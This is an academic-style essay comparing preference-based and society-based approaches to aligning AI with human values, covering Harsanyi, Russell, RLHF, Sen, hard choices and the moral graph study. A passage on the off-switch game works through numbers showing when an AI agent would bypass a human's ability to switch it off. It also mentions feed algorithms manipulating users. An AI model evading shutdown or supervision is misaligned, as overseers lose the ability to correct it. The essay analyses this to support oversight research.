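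Sensible people sometimes fail this test. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays at a friend's house for tea rather than going home. On the next visit, the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves. The choices seem inconsistent because going home and having tea were available both times, but the offer of cocaine changed what staying for tea would be like. An observer therefore has to describe the options well to infer preferences from choices.

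A person's ranking can usually be turned into numbers, called utilities, with higher numbers for preferred options. At first these numbers show only the order. To find out how strongly someone prefers one thing to another, economists use lotteries. Suppose Marta likes dog-walking best and clearing gutters least, with shopping for a neighbour in between. Dog-walking is assigned a utility of 1 and clearing gutters a utility of 0. If she would be equally content with a certainty of shopping and a lottery offering a 70% chance of dog-walking and a 30% chance of clearing gutters, shopping has a utility of 0.7.

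John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, outcomes can be assigned utilities such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The person must be able to compare any two options, and must prefer A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C. Adding the same chance of some third option to two lotteries must not reverse the person's preference between them. No option can be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it would outweigh any difference between the other options.

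The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice of fixed points on a temperature scale. Marta and Tomas may therefore not enjoy shopping equally, even if it has a utility of 0.7 for both of them.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

An agent that serves a group has to combine its members' preferences, and Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a few plausible assumptions leave little choice about how. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a version of the proof that needs almost no mathematics. It assumes that each person's preferences and the moral ranking of options all satisfy the axioms of expected utility. It also assumes a Pareto principle, under which two options that are equally good for everyone are equally good morally, and an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody is morally better. These assumptions imply that the moral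 ranking must order options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Harsanyi added that we should treat people equally, which makes the weights equal.

Suppose the mutual-aid group gives Marta and Tomas one weekly slot each. Each person's best slot has a utility of 1 and their worst has a utility of 0. Marta's utility for Sunday is 0.6, and Tomas's utility for Friday is 0.3. The moral scale runs from 0, where both get their worst slot, to 1, where both get their best. With equal weights, an arrangement that gives one person their best slot and the other their worst scores 0.5.

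Suppose Marta gets Sunday and Tomas gets his worst slot. Marta is indifferent between Sunday and a 60% chance of her best slot, and Tomas would be no worse off if we replaced her Sunday with that lottery. By the Pareto principle, the arrangement is therefore worth 60% of 0.5, or 0.3. By the same reasoning, giving Tomas Friday and Marta her worst slot is worth 0.15.

Comparing two coin tosses gives the value of assigning Marta Sunday and Tomas Friday. In the first toss, heads gives them those slots and tails gives both their worst slots. In the second, heads gives Marta Sunday and Tomas his worst slot, while tails gives Tomas Friday and Marta her worst slot. Each of them faces the same chances in both tosses, so the tosses must be equally good. The second is worth the average of 0.3 and 0.15, which is 0.225. The first is worth half the value of the Sunday and Friday assignment, so that assignment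 must be worth 0.45, which is the sum of their utilities with each weighted by one half.

But giving Marta her best slot and Tomas his worst scores 0.5, so the agent should do that, even though Tomas then has the slot he hates every week. Someone who finds this unfair can object to the step with the coins, because the two are treated alike however the first coin lands, while the second toss always leaves one of them with the worst slot. Some philosophers accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it for lotteries, and that rejection would block the proof at this step.

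Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that the theorem concerns utilities and not well-being. Utilities come from choices between lotteries, and they might rise more slowly than well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of about 4.5, whereas if one has ten units and the other none, the total is about 3.2. Adding utilities would favour the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same. Harsanyi replied that the risks people take show how much they care. If someone risks his life to escape from a government that has barred him from university, we have good evidence that education matters a great deal to him. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the link to utilitarianism differently. They start with an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by a utilitarian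 sum, and prove that if this observer's ranking of lotteries satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, the utilities in the sum must be the ones that represent people's choices between lotteries.

Another problem is that equal weights mean little unless we can compare Marta's scale with Tomas's. Harsanyi thought we do this by imagining ourselves in another person's position, with that person's tastes and upbringing, and assuming that people's basic reactions are otherwise much the same. He admitted that nobody can test this assumption directly, but pointed out that we rely on it whenever we believe that other people have feelings at all.

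*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to a powerful AI that would act on everyone's behalf, and points out that a system using any rule other than a weighted sum of individual utilities might choose something worse for every person. This holds only if everyone satisfies the axioms, and people who regard some values as incommensurable may be unable to rank every pair of options. However, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) derives a related role for weighted sums when each person has a set of utility functions instead of one.

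### Machines that are uncertain what people want

Harsanyi assumed that we know what people's preferences are, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell starts from the fact that a machine won't know them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes a "standard model" of AI in which people give a machine an objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks this is dangerous because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. For example, algorithms that select posts for social media are typically designed to get more clicks. According to Russell, they learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably, which may contribute to political extremism.

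Russell proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In what he calls an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible payoff and revises them as it observes what the person does.

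A machine that is uncertain about what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that treats a person's use of the off switch as evidence about what the person wants. Suppose an agent has drawn up a new rota for Marta. It gives a 70% chance that the rota is worth 10 units to her and a 30% chance that it would leave her 10 units worse off. If the agent imposes the rota at once, the expected gain is 4. If it switches itself off, the gain is 0. The expected gain is highest, at 7, if the agent shows her the rota and lets her switch it off, because she will do so only if the rota would make her worse off.

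The result depends on Marta making the right decision. Suppose she is wrong one time in ten. An agent that is certain the rota is worth 10 expects 10 units from going ahead and only 9 from letting her decide, so it has a reason to bypass her. The uncertain agent expects 6 from letting her decide, which is still more than the 4 it expects from going ahead. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proves, in a related model, that when the human is imperfectly rational, a machine will avoid supervision unless it is uncertain. But uncertainty may not be enough. If Marta is wrong four times in ten, the uncertain agent expects only 3 units from letting her decide, so it too does better by going ahead.

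Russell regards the problem of serving many people as open and lists several difficulties, including how to compare people's preferences and what to do about evil individuals. He also wants to prevent machines from changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. His proposal therefore gives machines a way to learn what people want but leaves most of Harsanyi's moral questions unresolved.

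### How a comparison becomes a training signal

Developers of language models apply a simpler version of this idea in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of response people pick. They then adjust the first model so that its responses get higher scores. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, also learns from comparisons but doesn't need a separate reward model.

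To get from choices to scores, researchers need a rule that connects the two. People are not perfectly consistent, so most researchers use the Boltzmann model, in which better options are more likely but not certain to be chosen:

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × *U*(*c*))

Here P(*c*) is the probability that the person makes choice *c*, *U*(*c*) is its expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, choices are random, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the best. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes:

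P(A over B) = exp(β*U*(A)) / [exp(β*U*(A)) + exp(β*U*(B))]

When β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons. In a reward model, the scores take the place of the utilities.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to tell her neighbour that she can't help on Saturday. Response A suggests a short, honest apology, and response B suggests inventing an illness. The reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. Since exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.4) is about 1.49, the predicted probability that a person will pick A is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or 69%.

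If the person picks A, training makes that choice more probable. The usual measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.37 here. If the person had picked B, the error would have been 1.17 and the correction would have been larger. If the two scores were changed directly with a step size of 0.5, each would move by 0.5 × 0.31, because the model gave B a probability of 31%. A would rise to about 1.36, B would fall to about 0.25, and the predicted probability of A would rise to 75%. In practice, training changes the weights of a neural network, so the scores of many other responses change as well. A limited number of comparisons can therefore affect the answer to a question that none of them covered.

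The calculation is simple, but it relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. The formula depends only on the product of β and *U*, so its predictions stay the same if both change sign. A person who reliably picks what she wants would therefore make the same choices as someone with the opposite wants who reliably picks what she doesn't want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out such possibilities. The designer can sensibly assume that people usually choose what they want, but has to make that assumption before interpreting the data.

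Pooling answers also makes a disagreement between two groups look the same as one person's hesitation. If 69 of 100 people pick A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is 0.8, whether everyone leans slightly towards A or 69 people care strongly about honesty and 31 care just as strongly about sparing the neighbour's feelings.

Researchers can learn more about people's preferences by choosing which decisions to observe. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) presents an analysis in which decisions under uncertainty can reveal more than obvious ones. For instance, if Marta visits a neighbour who is probably fine but might have fallen, her decision shows how she weighs a wasted trip against a missed emergency. The wording of a question also affects the answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the classic finding that people favour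 a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Preferences can be measured, but the results depend partly on the choices of the person who collects the data.

### Preferences that include other people

Defenders of the preference-based view can reasonably reply that preferences include concern for other people, though the case for modelling social values can make them sound selfish. Harsanyi held that most people's personal preferences are not completely selfish, though they favour family and friends over strangers. Parents who make sacrifices for their children do it mainly for the children's happiness, not their own. He thought people also have moral preferences, which guide them when they make themselves think impartially. To find out what these are, we can ask which society a person would choose to live in if they had an equal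 chance of occupying any position in it.

Marta's wish for a fixed rota is therefore already a preference for fairness. If she learned to care about fairness from her neighbours, and they from theirs, their rankings all reflect it, and an agent that satisfies those rankings also serves fairness. On this view, society helps explain why people want what they want, but the agent does not need to model society's values separately.

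This answer complicates the adding up. If Marta wants the retired man's path cleared purely for his sake, his benefit counts once in his own utility and again in hers. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, a reply to Harsanyi, presents this multiple counting as a reason to add up people's happiness instead. The effect could be quite unfair, because if ten neighbours are fond of the man and nobody yet knows the new family, the same help would count for more when it goes to him.

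Concern for fairness also affects the proof of Harsanyi's theorem. The simple version assumes that we can combine any outcome for Marta with any outcome for Tomas. But if Marta wants Tomas to have a decent slot, we can't fully satisfy her while giving him his worst one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that a form of the theorem holds without this assumption but no longer fixes a unique set of weights.

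### Filtering out bad preferences

Defenders do not want an agent to satisfy every preference. Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. In one of his examples, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Medicine A would cure him, and since he wants to get well, his true preference is for A.

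Harsanyi handled addiction in the same way. If an addict decides after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug, that is his informed preference, even if he can't resist taking it. On this account, the decision still belongs to the person whose life it is, so Harsanyi would also accept the opposite verdict from someone who had considered the facts with equal care. He noted that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in torment.

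Malicious preferences have to be excluded separately, because a sadist may be well informed and calm. Harsanyi would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice even when they are among a person's true preferences. In his view, utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and no amount of goodwill towards one person obliges us to help that person hurt another. Bad preferences are also a practical problem for machine learning. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* warns that systems which learn from human decisions could reproduce racism and sexism.

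The objection is that every filter needs a value judgment that does not come from the preferences it filters. Malice is the clearest case, since nothing in the sadist's own ranking marks his sadism as inadmissible and someone else has to decide that it is. Harsanyi knew he lacked a general rule for such decisions. He discussed the philosopher Leonard Nelson's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests, noted that Nelson had given no clear formal criterion for it, and said a satisfactory theory would be a major step forward.

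The filter for ignorance depends less on outside judgment, because in a case like Ron's it only corrects a mistake about how to get what the person already wants. Even so, someone must decide which facts are relevant and what state of mind is best for choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to determine a person's ideal preferences, and that paternalism is hard to avoid if other people decide which preferences count.

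A defender could use people's preferences about their own preferences as the filter. A spiteful person may wish he were less spiteful, and most of his neighbours may want an agent to ignore his spite. This would work where most people are kind. But in one of the societies Harsanyi criticised, many people might be content to despise a lower caste and want the agent to respect their contempt.

Harsanyi would discard the neighbours' view that newcomers should wait a year before asking for help if they hold it out of resentment. If they hold it because they think people should contribute before they take, it is a preference about fairness and should stay. The ranking is the same in both cases, so an agent applying the filter would have to find out why the neighbours want newcomers to wait. The preference-based view was supposed to make that information unnecessary, and it is therefore less neutral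 than it first appears. This does not show that social values are a better guide, because an agent that models them also needs some way to decide which ones deserve weight.

### How far alignment research relies on preferences

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined what value alignment researchers mean by values. They began with four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 in which values were a central concern. At least two co-authors answered a set of questions about each paper.

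Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values. 82% used preferences in place of values, while 9% based values on principles. 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

The choice of starting papers makes some of these results unsurprising. One of the four introduced deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, and the other three are about training language models as assistants or to follow instructions. Papers that cite them are likely to use the same methods, which, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge, have utility maximisation built in. The figures of 82% and 87% therefore describe one large and influential branch of alignment research up to 2024. They do not represent the whole field well, especially work on value-aware agents, which has different origins. The lack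 of definitions is a more significant finding, because researchers who use learning from comparisons can still define what they mean by values.

The annotators also agreed much more on some questions than on others. Smart and colleagues put average agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen figures in their table average about 70%. Annotators agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or principles, but 60.8% of the time on whether it treated them as individual or collective. The mean kappa for the second question was 0.028, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Smart and colleagues conclude that most papers took an individual approach. They may be right, but their annotations give little support for that conclusion. This makes the survey weaker evidence in the case for social value systems, which depends on the distinction between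 individual and collective values.

The survey is better evidence of a gap between the preference-based view and common practice. Harsanyi wanted to count the informed preferences of everyone in society, and Russell wants machines to remain uncertain about what people prefer. In some of the surveyed papers, however, other language models took the place of human judges. One of the four starting papers, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, is unusually explicit that the preferences it used came mostly from labelers OpenAI had hired and from OpenAI's own researchers.

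## The case that preferences leave out the values behind them

An agent that has recorded every choice Marta and Tomas have made will still have to help with decisions that neither of them has faced, so it must extend their past rankings to new options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rankings alone are a poor guide, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. A ranking shows which option a person prefers but not why, and the agent needs to know why to work out how that person would rank a third option.

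### One ranking, two reasons

Marta and Tomas both prefer a fixed rota to a free-for-all, in which whoever sees a request first can take it. Suppose a member now suggests a third arrangement, in which an app assigns the next day's jobs every evening to whoever has done the least work so far. This would share the work very evenly, but nobody would know until Friday night whether they had Saturday off.

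We can score each arrangement out of ten for fairness and for how well people can predict their free time. Marta weights fairness at 0.9 and predictability at 0.1, and Tomas does the reverse.

| Arrangement | Fairness | Predictability | Marta's total | Tomas's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Fixed rota | 7 | 9 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| Nightly assignment | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 |

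Marta and Tomas both prefer the rota to the free-for-all by exactly 5 points. So would anyone else whose two weights add up to 1, because the rota is 5 points better on each count. An agent that knew how strongly they preferred the rota would therefore learn nothing about their weights, and could not predict that Marta ranks nightly assignment first while Tomas ranks it last.

The same problem affects the comparisons that developers use to train language models. The similarly titled *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single comparison can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. Someone who picks a short, honest apology over an excuse about an invented illness may value honesty, or may just like short answers. These reasons would lead to different choices when the honest answer is long.

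Collecting more comparisons helps only if the agent also makes assumptions about what lies behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. We would naturally infer that she likes apples more. But a utility function that assigns a value of 1 to that exact sequence of purchases fits her behaviour just as well, and it does not help predict what she will buy next week.

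Psychological evidence that people construct preferences supports a slightly different claim. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in which people chose A over B but rated B higher on a numerical scale. Slovic concluded that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. If an annotator picks A in 75% of contexts, a defender of preferences can call this a weak preference for A, which according to the paper is often right. But the annotator might instead have no view, or might be responding to the order in which the options appear.

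These findings give reason to doubt that a recorded choice reveals a settled ranking, but they don't show that settled values lie behind the choice instead. If the order of the options can affect which one a person picks, it might also affect which value they think of first.

### Choice, welfare and commitment

Amartya Sen's objection to the preference-based view applies even to people whose choices are stable. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen argued that what a person will do can differ from what is good for her, although economists often treat her choices as showing both. He distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy if the thought of other people's suffering makes you ill and you try to stop it, and you will feel better if you succeed. You act from commitment if their suffering doesn't make you any worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something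 about it. A committed person may knowingly choose an option that is worse for her than another available to her.

Sen illustrated this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which he would have taken. The first says he would have taken the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he has. This would be a good answer if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy. But if he would have taken it because he thought good manners required it, he has lost something, even though he got the apple he would have chosen.

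Suppose Marta clears a retired man's path on a freezing Saturday because she promised to. An agent that inferred that she enjoys outdoor work might sign her up for it all winter.

Harsanyi could reply that he already separated people's personal preferences from their moral ones. Sen thought that two rankings were too few. Many commitments are to groups that fall between oneself and everyone, such as families, friends, local communities and social classes. An agent could represent each commitment with a further ranking, but it would need to know which ranking a given choice expressed.

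Surveys of users can blur a similar distinction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most people say they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up the answers may reasonably estimate how much enjoyment the model would provide, but it doesn't show whether the same people think, all things considered, that a company should offer it.

### Hard choices

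Sen's committed person knows what she will choose, but people cannot always rank their options. In a well-known example, a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to decide whether to join the Free French and fight the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother, and he could not find either option better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. This often happens when the values at stake have no common scale.

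Philosophers use the small improvement test to tell these cases from ties. Suppose the student learns that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought. If the two options had been equal, this would settle his choice, just as adding a coin to one of two equal piles of money would settle which to take. It doesn't, so the options were not equal. A utility function cannot represent two options that are neither equal nor ranked, because if two numbers are not equal, one is larger.

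Wang writes that the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks the reasons the world gives us don't settle hard choices. The values behind the options are roughly comparable, but there is no exact rate of exchange between them. Chang calls this relation parity. She and Wang agree that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they come to prefer one option, without learning any new facts. The student who does this partly changes who he is, which he would not do by tossing a coin.

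A minority of philosophers hold that, of any two options, one is always better or they are equal, even when we can't tell which. Some decision theorists also argue that people with gaps in their preferences are open to exploitation. Suppose Ines, another neighbour, slightly prefers her Saturday slot to one an hour earlier, but has no preference between either of them and a Tuesday slot. She might swap her Saturday slot for the Tuesday one, and then the Tuesday slot for the earlier Saturday one. Neither swap gives her something she likes less than what she held, but she ends up with a worse slot than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, answer that she can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule seems sensible, and it lets her keep the gaps in her preferences.

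Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise hard choices because their designers build them as optimisers. Some agents combine their objectives into one weighted score, which always ranks the options or ties them. Others use Pareto optimisation, which discards an option if another is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. But this method treats very different cases alike. Wang notes that it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since each does better on some objective, although nobody finds that choice hard.

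Records of people's choices reveal little about why they made them. A plane ticket to Lisbon doesn't show whether the traveller preferred Lisbon to Barcelona, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and talked herself into a preference.

Wang's claim is less convincing for language models, which readily describe a choice as hard when someone asks. Wang replies that the models are imitating a decision-maker by predicting text, not weighing objectives of their own. A user who only wants the model to hand hard choices back may not care about the difference. But Wang doubts that developers could train models to hand them back reliably, because data on human decisions rarely distinguish hard choices from cases of ignorance or indifference.

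Chang thinks a machine that faces a hard choice should stop and wait for a person. This is good advice for an agent planning someone's career, but a self-driving car can't wait for its passenger to deliberate.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model of human decisions that keeps values separate for longer than a utility function does. It has three stages.

1. **Evaluate.** A separate procedure scores or ranks the options for each evaluative concept. On fairness, Ines ranks nightly assignment first, then the rota, then the free-for-all. On predictability, she ranks the rota first and nightly assignment last.
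2. **Commensurate.** Another procedure combines these results where it can, in a way that depends on the context. The rota beats the free-for-all on both counts, so that comparison is easy. In a month when a few members are doing nearly all the work, Ines might let fairness settle the rest. In an ordinary month, she might leave the rota and nightly assignment unranked.
3. **Decide.** A final procedure chooses an action using whatever ordering the previous stage produced, gaps included. In an ordinary month, Ines rules out the free-for-all and could reasonably accept either of the others.

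People often act out of habit instead of going through these stages every time. In the model, habits are the stored results of earlier evaluations.

Most of the difficulty lies in the evaluations. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to doing it. An agent could in principle infer the concepts behind people's decisions from the decisions themselves, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that decisions alone contain too little information. They suggest also using the approximate meanings of words like "helpful" that language models learn from human text. Their model is a research proposal, and they report no experiments with it.

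### Standards for a role

If preferences come from values, shift over time and sometimes have gaps, it is unclear why an AI system should aim to satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead meet the standards of its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not claim to be certain what its user wants. It would help the user think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and it would refuse to harm others for the user.

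They argue that developers already do something like this. The annotators who compare a chatbot's responses usually judge how helpful, truthful or harmless each one is, not which one they would like for themselves. Their choices are evidence about a standard, even when developers describe the result as alignment with human preferences.

People affected by a system should also agree on its standards. This broadly contractualist proposal doesn't require them to rank all outcomes on a single scale. People with very different values can accept the same traffic laws, for example. Where negotiation is impractical, designers could use the standards people would accept if they negotiated. If no agreement is possible and the system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others, and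 they can only hope that people will then negotiate to avoid the worst outcomes.

Wang objects that the standards for a role can conflict and produce hard choices. A good assistant should respect its user's decisions and also care about the user's health. If Tomas asks for help planning a week of four-hour nights so that he can finish a project, these standards conflict, and there may be no correct way to weigh them. The objection is sound but less serious than Wang suggests, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues never claim that role standards remove hard choices, and their ideal assistant is supposed to notice them. The objection does show that training an ordinary optimiser on role standards would not be enough, because it would settle every conflict with whatever weights it had learned.

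### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, December 2025) extended the criticism from AI systems to the companies, markets and governments around them. An AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people if the operator's goals are bad for them. A social media platform reduces a user's wish for connection to a count of daily active users, and then to quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues want institutions and AI systems to work from the same richer account of what people care about.

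They set three requirements for such an account. It should distinguish values from other influences on behaviour, such as addictions and passing fads. It should represent values and norms that people hold collectively, not only individual goals. And it should include enough of a value's justification for people and machines to apply that value to new situations.

They argue that preference models fail all three. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her parents. If one community ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings make this look like a difference in taste, although each side has reasons that the other could examine and answer. Preference models also represent social meaning poorly. A person who bows in greeting is expressing respect in the way her community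 does, and it is odd to explain this as a private reward she gets from bowing.

Many developers now instead write values in plain-language documents that tell a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. Edelman and colleagues think this has problems of its own. If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems. If developers add "but be safe" after something goes wrong, they cannot predict how the new phrase will interact with the old ones. Plain text also doesn't restrict what can be written as a value. "Abolish the Police" may express a considered view about community safety or only show which side someone is on.

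The proposed alternative is "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. A model might include only criteria that people regard as part of living well, and exclude those that are just means to something else. It might require a norm to have a basis in a community's actual practice. It might also represent one value as an improvement on another, as when respect for a listener explains when honesty should give way to tact.

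Edelman and colleagues list the weaknesses of both this approach and its alternatives, and describe it as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their argument against plain text also applies more strongly to short slogans than to long documents with worked examples and explanations, which contain some of the structure they want.

### The moral graph study

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who later helped to lead the work on *Full-Stack Alignment*, ran the most developed trial of a thick model. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), they recruited 500 Americans, chosen to match the country's population in age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the trial (Meaning Alignment Institute, *OpenAI x DFT*).

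Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl asked what to do about a possible abortion, in the second, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and the third was about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account. If someone offered a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to when making them. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when making this kind of choice. One person's card included whether the answer would help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. The process produced a card for 97% of participants, including some who had begun with slogans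 like "Abortion is murder".

To find out how the values were related, Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. If most participants said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. They then ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, so that an arrow counted for more if it came from a well-supported value.

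Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". As more people took part, it rose towards the top under PageRank but fell slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. When participants saw their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, 89% said theirs was placed fairly. That is impressive for a subject like abortion, though each participant judged only the position of their own value, not the whole graph.

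Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether values transfer to new situations. Participants picked cards that other people had written for the same question 38.2% of the time, and cards written for a different question 38.3% of the time. These nearly identical rates could overstate how well values transfer, because the software had selected cards that resembled the participant's own value, which made cards from other questions more likely to be picked.

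The arrows are less well supported than the cards. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a persuasive story might sway people. They also don't know whether the method would work as well in countries with very different cultures.

The study shows that most people can describe what they care about in some detail and recognise the result as theirs. It doesn't show that an agent would act better with this information. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the graph, and they compared their process with a platform where people vote on one another's statements, not with the pairwise rankings that developers normally use to elicit preferences.

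### How much richer preference models can absorb

Defenders of the preference-based view can answer much of this. An agent that scores arrangements on fairness and predictability can learn how much weight each person gives them if it asks the right question. Anyone who prefers nightly assignment to the rota must give fairness a weight above 8/11, or about 0.73, so one more comparison would distinguish Marta from Tomas. Language models can also suggest features a designer has missed. *From Weights to Words* (2026) includes prompts for generating several distinct reasons why someone might choose either of two items, with one version for reasons rooted in personal values.

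Preference models can accommodate hard choices too. A vector-valued reward scores an option separately on each value instead of giving it a single total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this as one way to build their own three-stage model. Wang suggests giving an agent several ordinary reward models with slightly different weights and having it treat a choice as hard when the models disagree.

Suppose Ines would accept any weight on fairness between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.6, the rota beats nightly assignment by 7.8 to 6.4. At 0.8, nightly assignment wins by 8.2 to 7.4. If the rota scored half a point higher on each count, the models using these two weights would still rank the options differently, so the choice passes the small improvement test. If the options were identical, both models would score them equally. Wang has not tested this on a real system, but the ideas are familiar to people who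 work with utility functions.

The reply therefore works well against the claim that the mathematics of preference cannot represent values. It is a weaker defence of the view that preferences are all an agent needs, because how well a model represents values depends largely on its features, and somebody has to choose them. Edelman and colleagues point out that to discover whether a person values integrity, a designer must know to ask about keeping promises under pressure, or about telling the truth when it is unkind, and so must already have some idea of what integrity is. A designer who adds a score for fairness has put a value into the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as evidence of people's values. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether designers should name the values and check them with the people who hold them, or let a reward model learn its own features from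 a large set of comparisons.

Premise 4, that a record of preferences leaves out values or fails to hold them in a usable form, is therefore true of bare rankings but much less true of models with well-chosen features. A designer could build such a model separately for each person, without referring to society. But the table gives each arrangement a single fairness score, which Marta and Tomas can both use only if they mean roughly the same thing by "fairness".

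## The case for modelling the value systems of societies

The argument for modelling societies starts from the fact that people learn words like "fairness" from other people. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, call values "inherently social notions". They expect differences in how people rank values to follow social groups, because people who share a culture tend to weigh values alike. Their definition of a society's value system therefore gives each group its own ranking. A single ranking would misrepresent everyone who disagrees with it, and a separate model of each person would miss what members of a group have in common.

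Several of the usual arguments for modelling a society's values show only that an agent needs more than a model of its own user, which is fairly easy to establish. It is harder to show that the agent needs a model of the society, and not just many models of individuals.

### Values learned from other people

Sociologists such as Georg Simmel, Émile Durkheim and Talcott Parsons used "socialisation" to mean the process by which a society reproduces its values over time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues place their account in this tradition. Children, for example, learn what counts as a fair share, and how much fairness matters, long before anyone defines fairness for them. Socialisation doesn't fix people's values, since they later endorse some of the values around them and abandon others. But it would explain why people with similar upbringings often rank values in similar ways.

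On the preference-based view, though, the fairness Marta learned from her neighbours is already part of her own preferences, so the origin of a value doesn't settle where a designer should record it. In *Value alignment*, for example, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) presume that each society adopts a set of values, orders them and designs norms to foster them, but in their mathematics every value belongs to a particular agent, and a group's values are the result of combining its members' values.

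Socialisation gives designers a practical reason to model groups. If members of a group resemble one another, an agent can use data about some of them to predict the others, including a newcomer who hasn't made any choices yet. This reason wouldn't apply if the agent had plenty of data about everyone.

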